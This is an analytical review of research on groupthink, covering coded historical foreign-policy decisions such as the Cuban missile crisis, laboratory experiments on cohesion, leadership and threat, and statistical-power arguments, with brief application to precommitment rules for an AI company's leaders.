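In *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered* (1989), the political scientist David Welch re-examined the missile crisis because it was the best understood and most thoroughly documented of the 19 cases. He concluded that Herek and colleagues had relied on sources that looked incomplete in light of new evidence. Transcripts of meetings that Kennedy had secretly taped had begun to appear in the 1980s. Welch also questioned the team's conclusions and its criteria for good procedure. Herek and colleagues replied in the same issue with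 *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1989).

One disputed case out of 19 does not necessarily overturn a correlation. A defender of Welch might say the larger worry is that he picked the case with the best records, so the scores for more obscure cases are probably less reliable. Random errors would do little harm to the finding, since they usually make a real correlation look smaller than it is, but a consistent bias would do more. The early accounts of the missile crisis came largely from men who had served Kennedy and were proud of the result, and people remember a success as the product of careful deliberation. If the same thing happened in other cases, good outcomes would lead to favorable reports of procedure, rather than good procedure leading to good outcomes.

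The historian Qureshi thinks Janis was wrong about the missile crisis. She argues that Kennedy's advisers mistakenly assumed throughout that Khrushchev had put missiles in Cuba as part of a wider plot against West Berlin. In her view, he was responding to American missiles in Turkey and covert operations against Cuba. She adds that the White House smeared Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, as an appeaser for favouring a peaceful resolution without a naval blockade. If she is right, the case Janis used as a model of vigilance showed at least one of his symptoms of groupthink, pressure on a dissenter.

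The better reply to Welch is a repeat of the study on other cases. Schafer and Crichlow (2002), in *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, studied 31 decisions from 1975 to 1993, all outside the years that Herek and colleagues covered. They surveyed 21 foreign-policy experts about the outcomes. They defined each feature of the procedure in advance, then coded every case after extensive reading. In a regression, which estimates how much the outcome varies with one feature while the others stay fixed, both the structure of the group and the way it handled information were significantly related to national interests and to the level of conflict. Features of the situation mattered very little to the outcomes or to how well the group handled information.

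This result also helps answer the objection that some crises offer no good options. Such crises are likely to end badly whatever the president does, and the discussion will look cramped because there was little to discuss. If that explained the correlation, the situation should have mattered a good deal. *Decision-Making in U.S. Foreign Policy Crises*, a 2022 study, addresses the objection differently. It covers every American case in a standard data set of international crises, so the cases were not chosen for being famous failures, and it controls for the setting of the conflict and the difference in power between the two sides. Leaders' traits, their advisory structure and the political context still helped to explain how severe and how central the United States' use of violence was. However, using violence is not the same as making a bad decision.

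Schafer and Crichlow's later book, *Groupthink Versus High-Quality Decision Making in International Relations*, covers 39 cases across nine administrations and adds political leaders' personalities to the possible causes. Fulton (2010), in *Group Thinking*, praised its exhaustive statistics but called its title misleading. He had a point about the title, since a link between good procedure and good results doesn't depend on groupthink.

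### Which antecedents predict groupthink

The argument for precommitment depends both on a link between bad procedure and bad outcomes and on what causes the bad procedure, in particular whether threat does. In 1989 the psychologist Clark McCauley tried to identify the causes by re-examining Janis's seven cases, which he turned into eight.

He got the extra case by dividing the missile crisis in two. In what he called decision A, Kennedy's group quickly agreed that the missiles required a tough military response. In decision B, the group carefully considered which military response to make and eventually chose a naval blockade. Janis's praise applies to decision B. McCauley suggested that decision A was a case of groupthink, and Qureshi's complaint about Stevenson fits that reading well, because Stevenson was questioning the decision that the group had made quickly.

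McCauley then counted how many antecedents were present in each case, using a list of eight rather than Janis's seven. The counts below come from Esser's summary.

| Decision | Antecedents present, out of eight | Classed as groupthink? |
|---|---|---|
| Watergate cover-up | 8 | Yes |
| Vietnam escalation | 6 | Yes |
| Missile crisis, decision A | 6 | Yes |
| Bay of Pigs | 5 | Yes |
| Invasion of North Korea | 5 | Yes |
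| Missile crisis, decision B | 5 | No |
| Marshall Plan | 4 | No |
| Pearl Harbor | 3 | Yes |

The strict interpretation fits these numbers poorly, since only Watergate had all eight antecedents. The additive interpretation fits slightly better, since the groupthink cases average 5.5 antecedents and the other two average 4.5. But the commanders at Pearl Harbor had the fewest of all and still count as a groupthink case, so the number of antecedents is a poor guide to which cases involved groupthink. McCauley examined the antecedents individually and found that insulation, promotional leadership and homogeneity were the best predictors. Cohesion and situational pressures such as shortage of time did not predict groupthink.

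The result for cohesion means less than it seems to, because all eight groups were cohesive, so cohesion can't distinguish the groups that showed groupthink from those that didn't. Six of the eight showed groupthink, which fits Janis's theory that cohesion is necessary for groupthink but not sufficient. To test the theory properly, McCauley would have needed some groups whose members disliked each other or didn't care about belonging.

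Esser considers *Assessing political group dynamics* (Tetlock, Peterson and colleagues, 1992) the most comprehensive and rigorous study of historical cases. It covers Janis's seven cases and three more that Janis had suggested as likely candidates: the British cabinet's appeasement of Nazi Germany; President Ford's rescue of the crew of the *Mayaguez*, a ship Cambodian forces had seized in 1975; and President Carter's failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran in 1980.

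Their tool was a Q-sort, a way of turning a written account into numbers. A coder reads one author's book or article about a decision, then sorts cards bearing statements about how the group worked. The piles run from least to most characteristic of the group as that author describes it. Each pile takes a fixed number of cards, with few at the extremes, so the coder has to decide which features stand out and can't mark every fault as present. *The Group Dynamics Q-Sort in Organizational Research* (Peterson, Owens and Martorana, 1999) describes a 100-item version built for many kinds of group and source. Peterson, Owens and colleagues (1998) used a Q-sort to study the top management teams of seven large companies.

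Tetlock and colleagues also sorted the cards to describe imaginary groups. One showed textbook groupthink, and others showed different kinds of bad decision making or vigilance. They then compared each real case with these patterns. The historical accounts of all five failures Janis had described resembled the groupthink pattern, with Watergate the best example, and those of his two successes resembled the vigilant one. Appeasement also resembled groupthink. The two rescue missions did not, though Janis had thought they might.

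The Iranian mission shows why the method matters. In 1984 Smith went through Janis's list of symptoms and found all eight in Carter's group. Esser finds the Q-sort more persuasive because Smith's analysis was more casual. I would add, drawing on Tetlock's design, that a checklist records only whether some example of each symptom exists, and one can be found in any long series of meetings. A Q-sort also tests whether a different description fits the group better. Carter's mission ended in the desert with eight servicemen dead, so it also shows that a group can deliberate fairly well and still fail.

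The researchers then tested Janis's whole chain with a structural equation model, using a program called LISREL. The investigator draws the chain as arrows from causes to effects, and the program estimates how strong each arrow must be to reproduce the correlations in the data. The arrow from structural and procedural faults to concurrence-seeking was strong, as were the arrows from concurrence-seeking to the symptoms and from the symptoms to the decision defects. The arrows from cohesion and from the provocative situation to concurrence-seeking were weak. Tetlock and colleagues suggested a simpler model that leaves both out.

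In this kind of model, Janis's theory supplies the direction of each causal link, and the program estimates only its strength. The same strong correlation would appear if the causation ran the other way, with groups that already agreed letting their procedures lapse because there seemed to be nothing to discuss.

In their 1996 article *Antecedents of groupthink*, Schafer and Crichlow also examined the antecedents, using the same 19 crises as Herek and colleagues. They found that five conditions were associated with errors in handling information: no tradition of impartial leadership, no tradition of methodical procedure, overestimation of the group, closed-mindedness and pressure towards uniformity. The last three are the headings under which Janis grouped his eight symptoms, so only the first two are antecedents proper. Homogeneity and recent failure made no difference, which contradicts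 McCauley on homogeneity and Janis on low self-esteem.

Leadership is the antecedent with the best support across these studies. McCauley found it among his predictors, Schafer and Crichlow found it in a larger set of crises, and it was one of the structural faults that mattered in the study by Tetlock and colleagues. Procedure has nearly as much support, including from a case outside foreign policy. Neck and Moorhead studied the jury that tried the car maker John DeLorean for drug trafficking in the 1980s. According to Esser, they found five of Janis's seven antecedents but no symptoms and no decision defects. The other two antecedents were absent because the jury had no promotional leadership and followed a methodical procedure, and Neck and Moorhead gave most of the credit to the procedure.

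### Silenced or persuaded

McCauley also distinguished compliance, in which a member agrees in public without being convinced, from internalization, in which the member comes to believe the group's view. He classed four of his six groupthink decisions as internalization, as Janis would have expected, but he found compliance at the Bay of Pigs and in Vietnam, the two cases the theory relies on most. He suggested that a mixed group may be more prone to compliance, perhaps because people from different backgrounds keep their private opinions.

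If members are only complying, they still have doubts, which a leader can discover by asking each person privately or holding a secret ballot. If they have internalized the plan, even a secret ballot will be unanimous, so the group needs an outsider who has not sat through the meetings, or something its members wrote down before they were persuaded. An advance rule is therefore more useful against internalization than against compliance, at least if the rule stays in force when everyone has sincerely come to think it mistaken.

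Minutes don't show compliance directly, because they record only that a person agreed. The evidence usually comes from memoirs. Well-placed doubters about Vietnam and the Bay of Pigs wrote about their doubts or told historians about them after the policies had become embarrassing. Those two cases may have involved more compliance, or more people may just have had a reason to claim it.

The Dutch political scientist Paul 't Hart described a variant of groupthink in his 1990 study of the Iran-Contra affair, in which officials under President Reagan secretly sold arms to Iran and used the profits to support rebels in Nicaragua. As Esser summarises it, 't Hart found only three antecedents but all eight symptoms. He argued that team spirit was unnecessary, because strong ties to Reagan led people into "anticipatory compliance" with what they thought he wanted. He also distinguished two kinds of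 groupthink: Janis's defensive reaction to a likely failure, and collective overoptimism, when a group believes it has the chance of a great success. If he is right, groupthink can start when leaders feel no threat, and a rule that applies only in a crisis will not cover those cases.

### Why failures need successes beside them

Finding the symptoms of groupthink in most failed decisions is weak evidence by itself that the symptoms are dangerous, because they may be almost as common in successful decisions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that researchers find the symptoms in 80 of 100 failed decisions and 70 of 100 successful ones. Seeing the symptoms in a new case then raises the odds of failure by a factor of only 80/70, or about 1.14. If failure and success were equally likely beforehand, the chance of failure rises from 50% to about 53%. If only one decision in five fails, it rises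 from 20% to about 22%.

The result depends on how many of the successes showed the symptoms. If only 10 had, with the same 80 failures, seeing the symptoms would multiply the odds of failure by eight and raise its probability from 50% to 89%. A study of failures alone cannot distinguish these two cases, however large or careful it is.

Adding a few hand-picked successes to the sample does not fully solve the problem. Janis chose the Marshall Plan and the missile crisis because he thought the groups had worked well. Comparing the most notorious failures with the most admired successes will exaggerate the difference between ordinary ones. The case literature also has fewer vigilant groups to compare. By 1998 Esser could list ten confirmed groupthink cases and only five vigilant ones, two of which entered the literature as suspected cases of groupthink.

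The 19 crises studied by Herek and colleagues and the later samples from Schafer and Crichlow are better in this respect, because they include many decisions that nobody remembers as a triumph or a fiasco. They also support a more modest conclusion, that better procedure tends to go with better results. This conclusion has little to do with the most dramatic part of Janis's theory, in which a close group under attack deludes itself.

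### How far to trust the scores

Two careful readers can score the same group differently. Bertram Raven and Janis both checked for the eight symptoms of groupthink in the men around Nixon during Watergate, the case that Janis considered his best example. According to Esser, they disagreed about three of the eight. Raven found every symptom except collective rationalisation and stereotypes of the enemy, while Janis found every symptom except a belief in the group's own morality.

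Raven and Janis also disagreed about the causes. Turner and colleagues report that Raven traced the trouble partly to low political self-esteem, since none of Nixon's subordinates had ever won an election, but Janis saw no low self-esteem among them.

Written rules for coding help a little. Hensley and Griffin studied the decision by Kent State University's trustees to build a gymnasium annex on part of the ground where the National Guard had shot students in 1970. They required at least two examples of each antecedent or symptom of groupthink, never used one example for two of them, and threw out evidence from one source if another disputed it. They still found all seven antecedents and seven of the symptoms. Such rules prevent double counting but not hindsight bias, because the coder still knows that the decision caused an uproar. A fairer test would give coders only documents from before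 the decision, with the names changed, and ask them to predict the outcome.

The books that coders rely on are also not independent of one another. Historians of the same decision have usually read the same memoirs and each other's work, and anyone writing after 1972 may have read Janis too. When Tetlock and colleagues confirmed Janis's classification of his seven cases, they showed that his reading matched those of other authors, which was useful because he might have distorted the record to suit his theory. But the match doesn't show that the record was right, and declassified papers have since contradicted parts of the accepted story about the Bay of Pigs. Using several books per decision doesn't increase the number of cases, and ten is very few for a model with this many causal links.

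Hindsight could even have produced the main pattern in the 1992 results. Historians who think a decision was foolish will tend to describe the leader as overbearing, the procedure as sloppy and the discussion as closed, but they can call a team close-knit or hard-pressed without blaming anyone. If the coders were partly measuring the historians' disapproval, the structural faults, symptoms and defects would rise and fall together, while cohesion and threat would seem to have little to do with them. Schafer and Crichlow's 2002 study is less exposed to this problem because separate experts judged the outcomes, and it also found that structure mattered and the situation did not. I think a sceptic of Janis can fairly call that agreement the strongest evidence from the coding studies.

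The findings on threat come mostly from decisions that presidents made in international crises, so nearly all the groups were under some threat, just as McCauley's were all cohesive. Comparing these crises can show whether groups deliberate worse in more frightening ones, but the argument for precommitment depends on whether the same leaders deliberate worse under attack than in a quiet month. McCauley's division of the missile crisis into two decisions comes closest to holding the people constant, but the threat was much the same in both. Kennedy's group rushed into one decision and took its time over the other while the same missiles were in Cuba.

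## Laboratory tests of cohesion, leadership and procedure

Studies of historical decisions can show that overbearing leaders and hasty agreement go together, but not that one causes the other. Experiments can test for causation by randomly choosing which groups get an overbearing leader, but they are less realistic. Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, lists 15 experimental studies. In a typical one, students in groups of three to six spend 20 to 40 minutes on an invented problem and fill in questionnaires, and the researchers tape the discussion. The students' decisions have no important consequences for them.

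### Friends, strangers and a failing teacher

Matie Flowers published one of the earliest such experiments in 1977. Flowers took Janis to mean that cohesion and leadership work together, so groups should do worst when members are close and the leader presses for a favoured solution and a unanimous vote.

The experiment used 160 students in 40 teams, half made up of people who already knew each other and half of strangers. Flowers trained each leader to run the discussion either in a closed style, pressing for their own solution, or in an open one. The teams played school administrators deciding what to do about an ageing teacher who could no longer keep order in the classroom. Each member received some facts that the others lacked, so an observer could count how many of these facts came up in the discussion.

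Teams with open leaders proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts. Teams with closed leaders rated their leader as more influential, which suggests the leaders' training had worked. But teams of friends did no differently from teams of strangers under either kind of leader. Flowers concluded that it might be right to revise Janis's theory and "eliminate cohesiveness as a critical variable".

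The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. Knowing someone from class is a much weaker bond than the pride and loyalty that Janis saw in presidential advisers. Flowers also didn't rate the solutions, so we can't tell whether the teams with closed leaders made worse decisions or just reached similar ones with less discussion.

### Leana's layoffs

Carrie Leana's 1985 experiment was larger, with 208 students in 52 groups. Its cohesive groups were also more convincing, because their members had worked together on class projects, for about 15 weeks according to Rose. Each group read about six employees and recommended the order in which a company should lay them off. Leana picked leaders whom other students had rated as influential on earlier tasks. Some leaders stated a preferred solution early, while others encouraged everyone to take part.

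The leadership results agreed with those of Flowers. Groups with directive leaders proposed and discussed fewer solutions and tended to accept the leader's. But their members privately agreed with that solution less than members of the other groups did, so they were complying with the leader's view rather than internalizing it.

Cohesion had the opposite effect from what Janis predicted. The groups without a shared history censored themselves more, in that they mentioned fewer of the facts Leana had given them. Janis had granted that people who feel accepted have less to fear from objecting, and that seems to have been the stronger influence here. Aldag draws on Leana for a related explanation, that members of a mature group have settled their status and worked out how to reach agreement, so they are freer to challenge each other.

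One reason for caution about this result is that the experiment can't separate the effects of friendship and practice, since groups that have spent 15 weeks together have had time for both. Another is that a student who leaves out a fact may be shy or may think it trivial, which is different from hiding a doubt about the plan. Still, the leaders of an established company are more like Leana's experienced groups than like a room of strangers. If her result carries over to them, their years together are a reason to expect more candour.

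### Five more tests

The table below covers five other studies. Esser himself helped run two of them: Callaway and Esser (1984), in *Groupthink: Effects of cohesiveness and problem-solving procedures on group decision making*, and Ahlfinger and Esser (2001), in *Testing the groupthink model*. (The second appears to be the same experiment that Esser's review calls Richardson 1994, so anyone combining the reviews should count it once.)

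| Study | What differed between groups | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courtright 1978 (96 students) | Members heard that they were compatible, or that they probably wouldn't like each other; instructions to argue, to cooperate, or neither | Solutions offered, agreement, disagreement, quality of the solution | Compatible groups told to cooperate disagreed least; no effect on quality |
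| Fodor and Smith 1982 (40 groups) | A reward for the best group, or none; leaders with a high or low need for power | Facts shared, proposals considered, moral concern | Power-seeking leaders: fewer facts and proposals. Reward: no effect |
| Callaway and Esser 1984 (32 groups) | False feedback about compatibility; adequate decision procedures, or none | Agreement, disagreement, confidence, quality of the decision | No effects as planned; mixed support after the researchers regrouped the data |
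| Moorhead and Montanari 1986 (45 teams) | Nothing assigned; the teams differed in cohesion, insulation and leadership | Questionnaires on symptoms and defects, quality of the decision | Cohesive teams: less self-censorship, more alternatives. Insulated teams: fewer alternatives, poorer decisions |
| Ahlfinger and Esser 2001 | Leaders who promoted a solution, or didn't; members prone to conform, or not | All eight symptoms, facts, time taken, quality of the decision | Promotional leaders: more symptoms, fewer facts, faster decisions. Conforming members: no effect |

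Courtright asked groups of first-year students how best to recruit new students to the University of Iowa. He described Janis's theory as "essentially correct", which is too strong a conclusion from a single significant result. Turner and Pratkanis find it unsurprising that groups told to limit their discussion did so. However, the compatible groups followed the instruction more than the incompatible ones did, which supports Janis.

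Callaway and Esser gave their groups two tasks. In one, members imagined surviving a fire at sea and ranked the salvaged items by usefulness, which the researchers could score against an expert ranking. The planned comparisons showed no effect. The researchers then sorted the groups into three levels by how cohesive members said they felt. In this analysis, highly cohesive groups without adequate procedures tended to make the poorest decisions and groups of intermediate cohesion made the best, which is close to what Janis predicted. But sorting groups by members' own reports loses the benefit of random assignment, and researchers can usually sort data in several ways. The other task, a puzzle about horse trading, gave no support for Janis's prediction. Callaway and Esser attributed this to the puzzle having one answer that soon becomes obvious.

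Moorhead and Montanari studied teams that had worked together for about three months and were competing in a management simulation. The researchers did not assign any of the conditions they measured, so their results are correlations and, like those of the historical studies, leave the direction of causation in doubt. Contrary to groupthink theory, insulated teams felt less invulnerable and consulted experts more often, and teams with promotional leaders discussed more alternatives, although they discouraged dissent. Reviewers disagree about what the study found on cohesion and dissent. Aldag and Fuller report that cohesive teams had more dissent, while Esser reports that they discouraged it.

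The results for leadership are the most consistent across these studies. Esser counts four experiments that support Janis on leadership and one with mixed results. The experimenters produced the effect in different ways. Some trained leaders, some selected people who wanted power, and some told leaders to speak first. Esser reasonably treats that variety as a strength, since a flaw in one method can't explain every result.

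Experiments partly support the idea that poor procedures contribute to groupthink. Two of them, one by Courtright and one by Callaway and Esser, found effects only in cohesive groups. A third, on decision rules, was not designed as a test of groupthink. In a fourth, by Callaway, Marriott and Esser in 1985, better procedures only made groups take longer. That experiment also found that groups of dominant people felt less anxious, disagreed more openly and made better decisions than groups of less dominant people, so a team of strong personalities is not a problem in itself. It seems to become one when a dominant member is in charge and has already announced a preferred decision.

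### Less discussion or worse decisions?

Janis's theory is about bad decisions, but the experiments provide little evidence on decision quality. Turner and Pratkanis conclude that few of them found the poor decisions supposed to be the hallmark of groupthink. On leadership, they cite Flowers, Fodor and Smith, and Leana as finding no harm to performance, but none of those three studies seems to have scored the quality of decisions. Esser notes that Flowers didn't assess it and that Leana's layoff task had no expert answer for comparison. The measures he lists for Fodor and Smith are facts, proposals and moral concern.

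Ahlfinger and Esser measured decision quality, but they report effects of promotional leaders only on groupthink symptoms, facts discussed and speed. One experiment with a student task hardly shows that a domineering leader is harmless. Still, it means the best-supported result in the laboratory literature concerns the discussion rather than the quality of the decision.

A narrower discussion may do a group no harm. Aldag and Fuller cite the psychologist Charlan Nemeth, who argued that convergence on the majority's view is desirable when the majority is right. A chief executive who has already found the best option wastes less time by pressing for it. The harm comes when the leader is wrong and another member knows why. To test for that harm, an experiment would have to give the leader a bad plan and another member the fact that exposes it. The evidence that narrow discussion leads to bad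 outcomes comes instead from the coded foreign policy decisions.

### Different kinds of cohesion

A 1994 meta-analysis by Brian Mullen and three colleagues combined nine laboratory studies of cohesion and decision quality and found no overall relationship between the two. According to Esser, the data suggested that cohesion may go with poorer decisions when it consists of mutual liking and the group is large. The data showed no such pattern when commitment to the task or pride in the group held members together.

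Nine is a small number of studies to divide by both type of cohesion and group size, and the studies surely differed in other ways too. But a separate experiment with 46 groups supports the same conclusion. Bernthal and Insko (1993) distinguished social and emotional cohesion from cohesion around a task and, according to Rose, linked groupthink only to the social kind.

Hogg and Hains (1998) ran 118 groups, the most in Rose's list, and made half of them out of friends. Friendship went with weaker identification with the group, perhaps because friends already have a bond and don't need the experimenter's committee to provide one. If so, the friends Flowers seated together may have had less of the team feeling that Janis had in mind. Esser, following Turner and colleagues, criticizes most of the experiments on similar grounds, because the researchers did little to make the members think of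 themselves as a group.

Founders and executives who believe in their company's mission are united by pride or commitment, and the pooled experiments give no sign that this kind of cohesion damages decisions. A leadership team of old friends would be more worrying. Outsiders often call both kinds of team "close-knit", so their testimony is of limited use unless they explain what holds the members together.

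### Park's test of the whole model

Most experiments varied two of Janis's antecedents and measured a handful of consequences. Won-Woo Park tried to include all 24 variables in *A comprehensive empirical investigation of the relationships among variables of the groupthink model* (2000). He assigned 256 students to 64 groups of four and gave them a role-playing exercise of about 50 minutes, meant to resemble a complex and unfamiliar dilemma. He videotaped the discussions, analysed their content, and developed a questionnaire that covered every variable.

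Park tested 23 of the model's predictions about causes and effects and confirmed two. He called Janis's predictions "only partially correct". Aldag considers that far too generous and says that seven more of the 23 relationships were statistically significant in the opposite direction. Park's abstract reports the two successes but doesn't mention any reversals, so the figure of seven comes from Aldag, a longstanding critic of the theory.

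If Aldag's count is right, the reversals are more informative than the failures. Suppose that Janis's variables were unrelated, and that Park's 23 tests were independent and used the usual 5% threshold for significance. Luck alone would then produce two or more results in Janis's favour about one time in nine, and seven or more reversals about one time in a million. The second figure overstates how unlikely the reversals are, because the tests used the same 64 groups and so weren't really independent. Even so, the two successes could easily be luck, while the seven reversals probably mean that something systematic worked against the theory in those groups.

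Park's results may reflect the kind of groups he studied. He assembled them for the study and, according to Rose, acknowledged that such groups have little cohesion and that their decisions had no real consequences. Among near-strangers, a little more warmth probably makes it easier to speak, which would reverse the predicted effects of cohesion. It may have a different effect among people who have depended on each other for years. Park's study therefore provides considerable evidence about the model as a general theory of groups, but much less about a president's inner circle.

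### What 15 groups can show

A non-significant result may mean that there is no effect, or that the experiment was too small to find one. To tell these apart, we need to know the experiment's power, which is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect exists.

The effective sample size in these experiments is the number of groups, because four people who have just talked to each other for half an hour do not provide four independent observations. A study of 160 students can therefore amount to only 40 data points. If a researcher compares 15 cohesive groups with 15 others on some score, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2/15), or about 0.37 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of reaching significance at the usual 5% level, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the significance threshold plus 0.84 for the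 80% chance). That is 1.02 standard deviations, or 1.06 after a correction for small samples.

This is a very large effect, since the average group in one condition would have to outscore about 85% of the groups in the other. The next table gives the same calculation for other sizes, assuming the researchers divided their groups equally.

| Groups in each condition | Smallest difference with an 80% chance of detection | Chance of detecting half a standard deviation |
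|---|---|---|
| 10 (one cell in Flowers) | 1.32 | 18% |
| 15 | 1.06 | 26% |
| 20 (friends against strangers in Flowers) | 0.91 | 34% |
| 26 (cohesive against other groups in Leana) | 0.79 | 42% |
| 64 | 0.50 | 80% |

Flowers would have missed about two times in three a cohesion effect of half a standard deviation, which would be a respectable size in social psychology. Janis's own prediction is even harder to test because it concerns a combination. If cohesion does harm only under a closed leader, the researcher has to compare its effect under closed leaders with its effect under open ones. With ten groups in each of the four cells, the two effects would have to differ by about 1.8 standard deviations for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An experiment of this size cannot test the strict interpretation, which requires every antecedent at once.

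Poor measurement makes this worse. On the commercial questionnaire whose symptom scales proved unreliable, a true difference of one standard deviation would shrink to about 0.68 on the best scale and about 0.14 on the worst, which would be too small to detect.

Because these experiments had low power, their failure to find an effect of cohesion is weak evidence that there is none. Flowers and Leana did detect effects of leadership with the same number of groups, which suggests that leadership has the larger effect, at least in the forms the experimenters could create. Low power is less of a problem for the meta-analysis. If its nine studies had about 40 groups each, together they could detect a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations, although opposite effects of different kinds of cohesion might still have cancelled out.

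Low power also cannot explain significant results in the direction opposite to Janis's prediction. Leana found less self-censorship in cohesive groups, as did Moorhead and Montanari, and Turner and colleagues in the experiment that put groups under threat. The three studies used different tasks and different ways of producing or measuring cohesion, so they are unlikely to agree by accident. The laboratory evidence is against Janis on self-censorship, the symptom that matters most when an executive has doubts about a release.

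### Refuted, or barely tested?

Aldag and Fuller have become more critical of the groupthink model over time. In their 1993 review, they found that no study had fully tested the model and that none had produced results wholly consistent with it. They still credited Janis with stimulating useful research, and proposed a broader model of group problem solving to replace his. By 1998 they described a quarter century "virtually devoid of support" for the model. In 2022 Aldag compared groupthink to *el chupacabras*, a monster in Latin American folklore that people blame for dead livestock and failed crops.

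Aldag and Fuller also complained that the experiments used only students and hypothetical or simulated decisions, and often lacked a cohesive group. They doubted that most of this research was an appropriate test of Janis's theory. If they are right, the experiments' failures to support the theory can't count heavily against it, which undermines the rest of their case. Janis seems to have shared their view of the experiments, since his 1989 book cites none of them.

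Esser reviewed nearly the same studies in 1998 and thought it was too early to judge the theory. He thought the evidence on leadership supported it, but that the evidence on most other antecedents was too thin to draw a conclusion. He called the theory "alive and well" because it kept generating testable ideas, though it had not been validated. This is a modest defence, since a false theory can also generate testable ideas.

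Turner and Pratkanis call this impasse the disconfirmation dilemma, a term they take from Greenwald and Ronis. When an experiment fails to reproduce groupthink, the theory, the experiment or both may be at fault, and Janis defined his terms too loosely to tell which. More experiments would help, but Aldag thinks researchers have little incentive to run them. He suggests that reviewers treat a supportive result as something they already knew and dismiss a contrary one as heresy.

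Anyone who cites groupthink as a reason for a company to bind itself needs positive evidence, and laboratory studies provide almost none on cohesion. A psychologist deciding whether to keep studying groupthink can still side with Esser, because an undecided question is worth studying. The evidence on leaders who announce their preference early is better, and it suggests a remedy within the meeting, which is to have the leader speak last.

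In 2005 the psychologist Robert Baron offered another possible explanation for why the experimenters so often found no difference. According to Rose's summary, Baron argued that groupthink occurs in a far wider range of groups than Janis envisaged. If strangers with nothing at stake also suppress doubts and rush to agree, a comparison group of strangers will show the symptoms too, and adding cohesion will change little.

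Baron's reading keeps the symptoms of groupthink but drops most of the proposed antecedents. It also reopens Aldag and Fuller's question about what a weaker version of the theory adds. It weakens the case for precommitment too, because leaders who write a rule during a calm period would be prone to the same faults and would also need outside critics then.

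## The experiment that put cohesive groups under threat

Most groupthink experiments either left threat out or included it only in the story given to participants, as with the fire at sea. Turner and Pratkanis note in their 1998 review that threats of this kind rarely affected a group's decisions. In 1992, Turner and colleagues tried to create the laboratory conditions most likely to produce groupthink. They chose a problem whose solutions range from terrible to excellent, encouraged participants to think of themselves as a group, and threatened them with something they might care about. Their three experiments are the most direct test of Janis's claim that threat makes a cohesive group decide badly.

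### Joe and the video camera

In Experiment 1, 180 undergraduates worked in 60 groups of three as part of a class assignment. They played staff analysts advising a factory that makes instrument panels for cars. Output on one assembly line has fallen below standard, largely because work piles up in front of Joe, an ageing worker with limited abilities. N. R. F. Maier, who published the case in 1952, scored solutions from 1 to 7. A solution that the facts rule out, such as hiring more workers when none are available, gets 1. Promoting Joe is adequate but incomplete and gets 4. Rotating the workers every hour, so that work doesn't pile up, gets 7.

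Groups given this case tend to settle on the obvious solution of taking Joe off his station, which scores only 3, especially if nobody encourages them to look further. Turner and colleagues used this solution as a substitute for the favoured solution that a leader promotes in Janis's model.

To create cohesion, the researchers gave half the groups a name, such as Barracuda or Rattler, which members wore on tags. These groups then spent five minutes listing what they had in common. The other groups got no name and spent five minutes listing their differences.

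To create threat, the researchers set up a video camera in front of half the groups and told them that tapes of dysfunctional groups would be used in training sessions on campus and in companies. They also said the task was good at exposing people who overrate their own decision making. They told the other groups, which had no camera, that the case was only a pilot.

### Threat helped some groups and hurt others

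Two coders scored each group's solution. These are the averages:

| | Threat | No threat |
|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | 2.39 | 3.40 |
| No cohesion | 3.87 | 2.32 |

In the groups without cohesion, threat raised the average score by 1.55 points, perhaps because members tried harder. In the cohesive groups, it lowered the score by 1.01. This interaction, in which the effect of one condition depends on whether the other is present, was significant (p < 0.01), although neither condition had much effect on average. Ignoring cohesion, the threatened groups averaged 3.13 and the others 2.86, so a researcher who looked only at threat might have concluded that it hardly matters.

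The liberal reading of Janis predicted this pattern, including the poor result for groups with neither condition. On the strict and additive readings, those groups should have done well, but they had the lowest average. They had just spent five minutes discussing how little they had in common, which may have discouraged them. Since they did as badly as the threatened cohesive groups without meeting either condition for groupthink, a bad decision is only weak evidence of groupthink.

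Not every difference in the table is statistically significant. Groups with threat alone did significantly better than groups with both threat and cohesion or with neither, but groups with cohesion alone did not. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that cohesion hurts groups already under threat, and weaker evidence that threat hurts groups that are already cohesive. If the four conditions were equal in size, the published figures imply a standard error of about 0.59 for the 1.01-point difference between cohesive groups with and without threat, so that difference is not significant.

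Unfortunately, the second comparison is the one that matters for precommitment, because the leaders of an AI company already know each other but can still write rules before a threat arrives.

### What did not fit Janis's model

The threatened cohesive groups did not show the most symptoms of groupthink. Janis's model implies that they should have, because in it groupthink produces symptoms first and then a bad decision. On the questionnaires that members filled in afterwards, cohesion and threat had separate effects, and several of these were in the opposite direction to the one Janis predicted.

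Members of cohesive groups were somewhat more confident in their solution (5.86 against 5.46 on a seven-point scale) and thought it less risky (2.20 against 3.02), as Janis would have expected. But they were also more comfortable raising points others might dislike. Threatened members listed more positive thoughts about their solution, which the researchers counted as rationalisation. Threatened members were also less inclined to stop searching once they had an acceptable answer and, if anything, less annoyed by dissent. Neither cohesion nor threat changed how many objectives or alternatives members listed, how many facts they remembered, or how much further information they wanted.

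Turner and colleagues point out that members of such a group may not admit to faulty procedure, or even recognise it. They cite Janis's account of Vietnam, in which advisers who let a tame doubter speak could sincerely report that they tolerated dissent. That is fair, but it also makes the questionnaires poor support for Janis where they agree with him. Some of the questionnaire results are also weaker than the researchers report. They give p < 0.07 for the difference in confidence, but their test statistic (F = 2.91, with 1 and 56 degrees of freedom) implies about 0.09. This sort of error does not threaten the interaction in decision quality, whose p-value works out at about 0.003.

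The researchers also scored the ideas that groups discussed and then dropped, using the same scale as for the final solutions. The table below shows these scores beside members' ratings of how apprehensive, tense and stressed they had felt.

| Group | Solution chosen | Ideas rejected | Threat felt, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat and cohesion | 2.39 | 2.93 | 2.47 |
| Threat alone | 3.87 | 2.43 | 1.99 |
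| Cohesion alone | 3.40 | 2.02 | 2.01 |
| Neither | 2.32 | 2.58 | 2.38 |

On average, the ideas that the threatened cohesive groups rejected were better than the ones they adopted. If that is right, these groups had trouble choosing between options rather than finding them. The evidence is only suggestive, because the interaction for rejected ideas was marginal and the scores depend on what members remembered to write down. But it fits Janis's claim that these groups fail to go back to options they have dropped.

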